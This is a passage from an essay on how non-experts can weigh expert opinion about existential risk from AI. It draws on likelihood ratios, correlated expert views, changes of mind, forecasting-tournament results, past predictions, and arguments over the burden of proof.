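Even so, an unconsidered answer of 5% is some evidence against "zero concerns". People who build AI systems would presumably know of any simple reason why those systems could never be dangerous, and most of them don't answer 0%. Their answers hardly help anyone choose between 1% and 20%, though. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher figures, but they may have thought more about the risks because they were already worried. The same may be true of the link that Field found between knowing the vocabulary of AI safety and being worried.

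### Ten experts, or one expert ten times

Counting opinions makes sense only if each one adds new evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they always agree with him, but a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by hearing from a thousand followers.

Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. When two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim, the ratio for the pair is a product:

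ratio for X and Y = (ratio for X alone) × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

If Y copies X, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the second factor is one. Someone who adopts X's view only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

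Suppose ten experts all say a claim is true, and the first one's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3. The table shows how much the other nine add for a listener who initially gave the claim a 1% probability.

| How the other nine reached their view | Combined ratio | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently, also with a ratio of 3 | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 99.8% |
| Each leaned heavily on the others, and was only 1.2 times as likely to agree if the claim is true | 3 × 1.2⁹ ≈ 15 | about 14% |
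| Each repeated the first | 3 | 2.9% |

A listener who hears ten people say the same thing can't tell which row applies without knowing something about how they came to believe it. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field are so often influenced by the same person. But he also counts a second expert's agreement if that expert listened to the first expert's reasons, looked for objections the first had missed, and found that they failed.

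Many worried researchers learned the case for AI existential risk from the same few writers, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so a mistake in those texts could affect hundreds of opinions. Sceptics also share a few arguments, such as the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms, and many of them draw on the same daily experience of AI systems failing at simple things. If that experience is a poor guide to later systems, it misleads everyone who relies on it.

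Some of the recent alarm at Anthropic is plainly connected. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the week Coxon resigned and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that they "really do earnestly believe" it and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Hinton then called 10% reasonable when an interviewer asked him about Coxon's claim. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and Hinton was reacting to a number put to him, so these are not three independent estimates, though a newspaper reader might count them that way.

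Hinton usually gives a figure of 10% or 10–20% in public, but Yudkowsky and Soares say on their book's website that his "independent personal assessment" is above 50%. Perhaps he lowers his own estimate because colleagues he respects are less worried. If so, a listener who takes his public figure and lowers it again because LeCun is less worried counts LeCun's view twice.

Copied opinions are easiest to see in language models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' median in the 2024 survey. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts. If so, the models' answers add almost no evidence for someone who already knows the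 polls.

### Statements with many signatures

More than 300 AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, so a researcher who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as one who puts it at 50%. It is therefore poor evidence about the size of the risk, though it is good evidence, as are the surveys, that concern extends well beyond a few eccentrics. Signatories may also know who has already signed, and some will sign because they trust Hinton or Bengio, so a listener who has already counted those two opinions would be counting them again.

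A set of interviews can resemble such a statement. In September 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample and that safety staff are overrepresented. Viewers can learn from the reasons these people give, but the interviews don't show how common their views are inside the companies.

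In the same month, more than 20 researchers from companies and universities signed a joint paper on a possible intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and improve AI faster and faster. Its most concrete claim, as reported in Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026), is that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites what is probably the same paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Cambridge group.

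The mix of employers makes it hard to dismiss the paper as advertising for any one of them. But twenty people agreeing on one text do not amount to twenty independent forecasts, because they rely on the same trends and will all be wrong if those trends break. Co-authors also have to find wording that the most cautious of them will accept, which may explain the phrase "some tentative extrapolations". This makes the modest claim more credible, but it is very little evidence of what any one author privately expects. An intelligence explosion would also affect how capable AI becomes and how soon, but would not necessarily lead to extinction, since people might be able to control the result.

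The 2023 survey also asked about such a feedback loop, and the median respondent gave the argument for it about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate was 20% for the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task. The paper therefore defends a possibility that many researchers in the field already took seriously.

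### Two Turing Award winners against one

People who cite the 2018 Turing Award winners often treat their opinions as votes, with Hinton and Bengio worried and LeCun not. If each opinion had a likelihood ratio of 3 and the three men had judged independently, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × ⅓ = 3, the same as for one worried expert. But they aren't fully independent, since LeCun worked in Hinton's research group after his doctorate and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. They know much the same things about neural networks and still disagree, so that knowledge alone evidently doesn't decide the question.

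*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay, argues that the three pioneers deserve more weight than most people on AI risk, but less than leading experts deserve in other fields, because nobody is a real expert on this question. They backed neural networks for years when most of the field did not, and they turned out to be right. But the essay argues that they were partly right for the wrong reason, since they admired the brain and modern networks owe their success to other things. They have also done little of the recent work on the largest models, and they failed to foresee how fast that work would progress. On this view, a friend of the author's who changed his mind after hearing Hinton had moved too far.

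In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that disagreement on this scale is a sign of an immature field. They guess that nearly all the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe. An immature field can still produce powerful AI, they argue, because engineers grow neural networks by training and can make them more powerful without understanding how they work. Immaturity is usually more reassuring, as with physicists who still argued about the basic properties of matter and were nowhere near building a bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the disagreement doesn't prove their thesis, and they tell readers to judge the arguments.

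The modest part of this argument is persuasive. If experts can't agree whether a machine will be dangerous, a listener shouldn't conclude that it is safe, especially while companies keep making it more powerful. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project is uneven. Its scientists could agree about what a nuclear war would do because the war was assumed. Whether one would happen was a political question, and physicists might well have disagreed about it. Much of the dispute over AI is similarly about what companies and governments will do, which even a mature science of neural networks wouldn't settle. The science's immaturity also weakens confident predictions on both sides, including Yudkowsky and Soares's.

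### When an expert changes sides

LeCun has dismissed the danger throughout, while Hinton and Bengio became much more worried as AI improved. Many people find a convert more convincing than someone who has said the same thing for decades. In *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* (2020), the philosopher Dax Bennington agrees that converts sometimes deserve extra weight, but only if the change appears to rest on evidence and the expert is free of cognitive biases that would explain the change.

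Bennington's favourable example is Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted climate change but came to accept that people are its main cause. A more doubtful one is Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who has claimed that a piece of an alien craft may be orbiting Jupiter. Loeb's willingness to put up with his colleagues' scorn might mean that he has good evidence, or that he enjoys the attention. Holding a belief despite the personal consequences is therefore weaker evidence for it than people often assume.

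Likelihood ratios show why a change of mind can be informative. Suppose a researcher who has worried for twenty years has a 95% chance of still being worried today if the danger is real, and a 90% chance if it isn't. His original opinion may have been good evidence, but the news that he still holds it has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06 (95% divided by 90%). Suppose a sceptic has a 20% chance of becoming worried if the danger is real and a 4% chance if it isn't. The news that he has become worried has a ratio of 5. These figures are invented, and the second pair assumes that the sceptic responds to evidence. If he was equally likely to become worried whether or not the danger was real, for example because a frightening film would have persuaded him either way, the ratio is 1 and his change of mind is not evidence.

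An expert's change of mind can also look like stronger evidence than it is, because it cancels the evidence from their earlier view. A listener who had counted Hinton's earlier calm as evidence against the danger, with a likelihood ratio of ⅓, has to undo that before counting his alarm at 3, so the listener's odds rise ninefold. Someone who first heard of Hinton after he became worried should only triple their odds.

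According to a comment under *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, Hinton said in a 2023 interview that his concern began while he was working on a learning method closer to the brain's. He concluded that backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a neural network by tracing its errors backwards, was going to be better than any method inspired by the brain. This fits Bennington's first condition well, because it was a technical discovery in his own specialty and went against a preference he had held throughout his career. But the discovery was about how capable AI can become, and it doesn't show that a capable system would seek power or that people couldn't stop it. His change of mind is therefore strong evidence for the first premise in Carlsmith's table and much weaker evidence for the later ones.

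Bengio has described his own change in similar terms. He had expected such AI to take decades or centuries, and now thinks it may be a few years away, as International Business Times reports. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was worried long before 2026, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In these cases, the expected date has changed most. All three men were also watching the same rapid progress, so a listener can't treat their changes of mind as three independent pieces of evidence.

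Researchers who change their minds or resign make the news, while those whose views stay the same rarely do. The AI Impacts surveys provide a partial check on this bias. Between 2022 and 2023, around the time of Hinton's public warnings, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, they came to expect advanced AI much sooner. Most researchers seem to have shared Hinton's surprise at the speed of progress without drawing his conclusion about the danger.

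LeCun saw the progress too and did not change his mind, which is evidence against the risk if real signs of danger would have changed it. But if he is attached to a position he has defended in public for years, as he may be, his unchanged view is no better as evidence than that of someone who has always been worried. The experts who did become worried are also less reliable than they may seem, because they admit that they misjudged the speed of their own field for most of their careers.

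## What track records and forecasts can show

Non-experts can check some predictions that only experts can make. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only have guessed whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, outsiders can infer that she knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. Goldman therefore thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Unlike credentials, a record of correct eclipse predictions doesn't depend on what other experts think of the astronomer.

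The inference works best when a lucky guess is unlikely. A doctor who picks the right drug from tens of thousands probably didn't guess, and neither did the engineers who found a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. Yes-or-no predictions are easier to get right by chance. If 1,000 pundits each tossed a coin to answer five such questions, about 31 would get all five right, and those 31 might be the ones we hear about.

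Nobody can score a prediction of human extinction after it comes true. Outsiders can score the same people's predictions about nearer matters, such as how well AI will do on an exam, but then they have to assume that skill at these carries over to the distant question. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) proposes, half in jest, a bolder version of this assumption. It suggests that people who want to know whose economic theories are right, without learning economics, could look for economists who believed that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture when that was still a fringe view. Those economists picked a true idea out of one confused debate, so they might be able to do it again in their own field.

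### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to compare people who know about particular dangers with people who are good at forecasting. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or other threats. The rest were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win prizes for arguments that helped others forecast better.

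Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians. "Extinction" here includes the world's population falling below 5,000.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
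| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

This definition of extinction excludes a future in which billions of people survive under the control of machines, so the figures should be lower than estimates of total existential risk.

The last two rows come from a survey after the tournament, which had fewer respondents and slightly different wording. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Without any assumption about AGI, its respondents' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 0.225% among superforecasters and 2% among experts. Assuming that AGI arrives raised both figures but still left the experts' six times as high as the superforecasters'. When the forecast was extended by another century, the experts' figure was little more than twice the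 superforecasters'. This suggests that the two groups disagreed less about when AGI would arrive than about what would follow it and how soon. Only 23 experts answered, however, so the exact ratios mean little.

The table also shows why waiting will not settle which group is right. Both groups expect humanity to survive to 2030. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 99.9999% and the experts 99.98%, so survival would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002 in favour of the superforecasters. Even survival to 2100 would give a ratio of only about 1.03 (99.62% ÷ 97%). Survival would be much stronger evidence against a forecaster who was nearly certain of disaster by a date that has since passed.

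### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that this was a disappointment because the experts, who had the knowledge, and the superforecasters, who had the skill at prediction, were supposed to converge on good estimates by talking to each other. In a later project of the institute's, the estimates of the worried and sceptical groups were even further apart, at 20% and 0.12%.

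Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the deadlock puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had no reason to fear embarrassment over forecasts for 2100. In support, they report that the firmest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate is a real mistake, but the difference between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems has no reason to predict anything unusual for the next two years.

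Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the announcement, one says that a single early forecast took about 90 minutes and that feedback usually arrived more than a week later, when he had forgotten his reasoning. Another doubts that he has ever changed his mind in a written comment thread.

The experts were not a random sample either. Another comment quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and a commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. So the 3% figure may reflect which experts chose to spend a summer on the tournament more than it reflects the views of AI researchers in general. Still, it is lower than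 the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, possibly because that survey also counted disempowerment.

The institute needed to reward good forecasts about dates after 2030 long before anyone could check them. It used reciprocal scoring, in which participants give their own estimates and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Those who predicted other people's answers best were less worried than the rest. In the top fifth by this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts.

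If people with this skill are also more accurate about the world, we should give more weight to the low numbers. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting one another. They are a fairly small social circle and have discussed forecasts together a lot, so they may just have known what their friends would say. The top fifth of experts was also only five people. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for this kind of research, concedes that any gains might be modest and might not extend beyond a planning horizon of one to five years.

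### Marking the near-term questions

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the last column divides one group's probability by the other's.

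| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

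The experts did better on every row, though they too thought each outcome less likely than not. The ratios multiplied together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so together they are perhaps not much stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

Superforecasters came closer than experts on green technology, the reverse of the AI results. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts on these questions may have been different people from the experts on AI, but both groups expected more from technology than the superforecasters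 did. Someone who looked only at the AI results might credit the AI experts with special insight, when their accuracy could partly reflect a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those. They would not help with forecasting extinction. The no-change rule, for example, would predict survival every year, so its record would be perfect until extinction happened.

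The institute's most useful result for non-experts is that participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to their worry about long-term risks. When it divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the groups' views on long-term risks did not differ consistently, and all the correlations were close to zero. A non-expert could not have settled on an estimate of AI risk by copying the good forecasters, because some of them gave high estimates and others gave low ones.

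This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. The score covered nuclear weapons, renewable energy and other subjects as well as AI, so someone might have scored well overall while being badly wrong about AI. With so few questions, chance could also have hidden a modest relationship. A commenter on the tournament's announcement observes that several forecasters who did especially well in Scott Alexander's prediction contests, including the Samotsvety team, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. He admits that the sample is tiny and that he noticed the pattern partly because he is worried himself.

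In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute compared a newer expert panel's forecasts with recent benchmark results and found signs of the same error, concluding that the median expert seemed to be underestimating AI progress. Readers who rely on expert forecasts should therefore probably expect AI capabilities to arrive somewhat earlier than the experts say. This adjustment has a smaller effect on estimates of extinction risk. In the survey after the tournament, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, so even fully correcting their doubts about AGI would have left them well below the experts.

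More of the questions are due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will again favour the experts, by a factor of nine, on a question about how capable AI has become.

### Yudkowsky's predictions

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky was then saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He is an obvious person to defer to, since he helped invent the case for AI risk and has probably thought about it for longer than anyone else. Garfinkel based his argument mainly on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

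- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, which would let people build machines atom by atom, to arrive suddenly and "no later than 2010". He thought it would wipe out humanity by default.
- In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to create an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself, without much computing power. Shortly afterwards it would take over the world.

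Garfinkel counts the first two as plainly wrong. The third has not failed outright, but he thinks it looks very overconfident now that AI has advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data. Hanson had said Yudkowsky was underrating both, though Hanson also erred by praising Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end. Garfinkel adds that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the risk from AI at around 50% based on arguments that still had important gaps, and that Yudkowsky has never publicly reckoned with this record.

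The choice of examples is the main weakness of the case. Garfinkel calls them cherry-picked and says a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. In later reflections on the post, he says he used the first cases that came to mind and concedes that he under-supported his conclusion about how much people should defer. Anyone who has written about the future for 25 years will have made some bad predictions, so a few are weak evidence unless we know how many good ones there were. Garfinkel still defends the nanotechnology example against the charge that it is no worse than a silly school essay. He argues that few 20-year-olds decide a new technology will soon kill everyone and found an organisation to prevent it, and that the prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI.

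Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to how Garfinkel assessed Yudkowsky's track record. Ngo thinks anyone who does original work on a difficult question will have a mixed record, and that other people have cleaner records largely because they never made big claims. He also suspects that Yudkowsky states his own reading of the arguments, while more cautious people first adjust theirs towards the views of those around them. If so, scoring both on accuracy favours the cautious, who may have contributed nothing new. Ngo accepts that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but after correcting for that he would give Yudkowsky's view considerable weight.

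Garfinkel replied that being original is different from giving reliable probabilities. The first person to take the theory of a laboratory origin for Covid-19 seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have been early because they became confident on too little evidence. Garfinkel seems to be right about probabilities. If a source's estimates need a large correction of unknown size, they are of little use to a reader who wants to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Ngo has a stronger case about whose arguments to read first.

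Ngo thought the best evidence for Yudkowsky was that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward his views over the previous decade. But Garfinkel suspected that some of its members were deferring to Yudkowsky, or to people who deferred to him. If so, they would be more like the followers of Goldman's guru than independent judges.

The nanotechnology forecast matters most to someone who treats Yudkowsky's alarm as evidence in itself. If he would have predicted catastrophe from any sufficiently powerful technology, then he was likely to predict it from AI whether or not AI is dangerous, so his prediction is almost no evidence of danger. He has, however, asked people to judge him on his arguments. Garfinkel himself put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low or middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

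### Sceptics' predictions

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that a system trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this. By the spring of 2023, chatbots built on language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun can reply that producing the right words is not the same as understanding the physical world. But if he meant that, his claim was esoteric, and a correct answer from a chatbot could never have counted against it.

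An older mistaken forecast came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Mathematical Olympiad is better evidence than either mistaken forecast, because they gave a probability and answered a fixed list of questions that someone else had chosen.

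Doubters have often been right as well, as they were about Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. It had not done so after five years, and hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists.

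These examples are as hand-picked as Garfinkel's, and a reader who collected others could make either side look foolish. They do suggest that enthusiasts tend to be wrong about how soon a machine will take over a whole job, while sceptics tend to be wrong when they name a particular thing a machine will never do. LeCun's miss is therefore a reason to be careful with his claims about the limits of language models, even though that is the part of the AI risk question closest to his expertise. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could control a highly capable system, because all of these predictions concern what AI can do and when. Nobody on either side has a long record of predicting what such systems do when people try to correct them.

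### Rutherford and Szilard

Researchers worried about AI, among them Stuart Russell, like to cite a mistake by Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year, was irritated when he read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards, while walking in London, he realised how Rutherford might be wrong. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the process would grow by itself. Szilard was in Chicago in December 1942 when Enrico Fermi's team produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Less than three years later, the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

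A layperson in 1933 who worked through Goldman's list would have sided with Rutherford. Rutherford had a Nobel prize, the respect of nearly everyone in the field and an unmatched record of discoveries about the atom, while Szilard was a refugee without a post who had done little nuclear physics. Rutherford was right that the methods of the time used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a different one. Szilard himself nearly gave up. He had assigned a secret patent on the idea to the British Admiralty, but in December 1938, after years of experiments with the wrong elements, he suggested withdrawing it. That same month, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split.

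The story shows that a leading authority can confidently dismiss a technology only a few years before it arrives, but not how often this happens. Suppose eminent scientists have publicly dismissed 100 proposed technologies. Whether they were right about 95 of them or only 50, a storyteller could find an embarrassing mistake to recount, so hearing about one has a likelihood ratio of about one and shouldn't affect how much anyone trusts LeCun. To learn how often such dismissals are wrong, we would have to list them before looking up how they turned out, and include the forgotten ones that were correct, such as the many dismissals of perpetual motion machines. A sceptic can also answer with the story of a young outsider who warned in 1999 that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by default, and 2010 passed without it.

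## Who has to prove what

When arguments and track records leave a dispute open, each side tends to say the other has the burden of proof. Worried researchers want sceptics to show that superhuman AI would be safe, and sceptics want worried researchers to show that it would be dangerous. Nobody can currently prove either, so whoever wins the argument about the burden seems to win the whole dispute. But people use "burden of proof" in at least three ways, and someone who has one kind of burden may not have the others.

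### Duties, starting points and thresholds

In conversation, a burden of proof is a duty to support what you have said. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) distinguish this duty to produce evidence from the requirement to have it. They compare evidence to a visa, which a foreigner needs in order to be in the country but only sometimes has to show. Someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct usually doesn't have to defend the claim, while anyone who denies it should explain why. The duty also passes back and forth. Once Yudkowsky has given a reason for expecting disaster, a critic who still disagrees should say what is wrong with it.

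People also speak of a burden of proof when a claim starts with a low probability. If a friend says she saw a fox in a London park, you will probably believe her, but if she says it was a wolf, you will want a photograph. Even if you can't think of an argument against her claim, the wolf remains improbable because of what you already know about wolves and London.

A burden of proof can also be the amount of evidence someone needs before acting. Aijaz and colleagues imagine a man whose ladder is too short to reach the gutters he has come to clean. He shouldn't climb his brother's ladder without good evidence that it is safe, even if he has no reason to believe it is dangerous, because a fall would be far worse than a dirty gutter. Aijaz and colleagues argue that a claim and its denial have to meet the same standard when people only want to know the truth, and that the standards differ when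 one mistake would do more harm than the other. The wolf example fits this view, because what you know about London is evidence against the wolf. *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) draws a similar distinction between courts, which have to reach a practical decision, and discussions, which often aim only to make a belief stronger or weaker.

People arguing about AI risk often establish one kind of burden of proof and then claim another. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls their thesis an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. That objection concerns how probable the thesis is to begin with. The review also objects that their proposed ban on AI research would be authoritarian, which concerns what to do. Both objections are fair. But the review ends by recommending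 policies for "real risks", such as cyberattacks and economic disruption, and omits extinction. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that disaster is inevitable, it doesn't follow that policymakers can ignore it.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) takes the opposite approach. He criticises an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering, and argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit for an acceptable risk to the species, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights. This is a threshold for action, but Price goes on to conclude that we should be sceptical of people who dismiss the risk, even if they are experts in the field. If LeCun had good reasons to put the risk at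 one in a million, the number of lives at stake would not make those reasons any worse, though a risk of one in a million might still be too high to accept.

Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer will satisfy only people who already accept those estimates.

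Neither side can avoid the conversational duty to give reasons by presenting its plan as the default. *Burdens of Proposing*, a paper on how groups deliberate, argues that anyone who proposes a course of action has a burden of proof, even if they don't recommend taking it. On this view, a company that proposes to build superhuman AI and a campaigner who proposes to ban it both have that burden.

### Extraordinary claims

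The slogan in Reason's review is older than the dispute about AI. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces the idea to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the wording in 1979 while discussing levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and Deming complains that people have since used the slogan to dismiss anything unfamiliar.

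Likelihood ratios give it a definite meaning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 999. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. To get from one to the other she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of

(1 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 ÷ 999) = 999 ÷ 9 = 111

The table shows what other readers would need.

| Starting credence | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 95% |
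|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 | 18,981 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 1,881 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 171 |

Evidence with a ratio of 111 would hardly ever turn up if the claim were false. Even if the reader were certain to see it if the danger is real, her chance of seeing it if the danger is not real would have to be less than 1%. Seven independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 each would together give 128, so she doesn't need a single dramatic discovery. The ratio measures the strength of evidence, not its form, so the evidence doesn't have to be a mathematical model or a published experiment.

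Evidence can be too weak to convince the reader and still raise her credence. If she starts at 0.1% and finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, her credence rises to about 1%. She can then truthfully say that the case has not convinced her, but not that there is no evidence for it.

All of this depends on the 0.1%, and the slogan gives no basis for that number. Deming prefers the philosopher David Hume's standard, on which a claim is extraordinary if a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts it, not merely if it is new or unpopular. The claim that a man rose from the dead is plainly extraordinary on this standard. The claim that superhuman AI would destroy humanity is harder to classify. Humanity has survived every invention so far, but nobody has yet lived alongside a machine more capable than people at nearly everything. Deming mentions a man who has lived only in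 the tropics and hears that water can turn solid. His many observations of liquid water don't contradict this, because he made none of them at freezing temperatures.

### What to compare AI with

A common way to choose a starting probability is to look at how a group of similar cases, called a reference class, turned out. People who argue about AI risk have proposed several reference classes.

| Reference class | What usually happened | Why AI may not belong in it |
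|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of doom | The world did not end | Many rested on scripture or omens rather than on a mechanism that others could examine |
| New technologies | People adapted and were mostly better off | Earlier technologies did not make plans of their own |
| More capable species meeting less capable ones | The less capable lost territory, and some died out | People do not choose how a rival species develops, but they do train AI |
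| Trends in computing | Growth continued for longer than doubters expected | A trend in capability does not show what capable systems will do |

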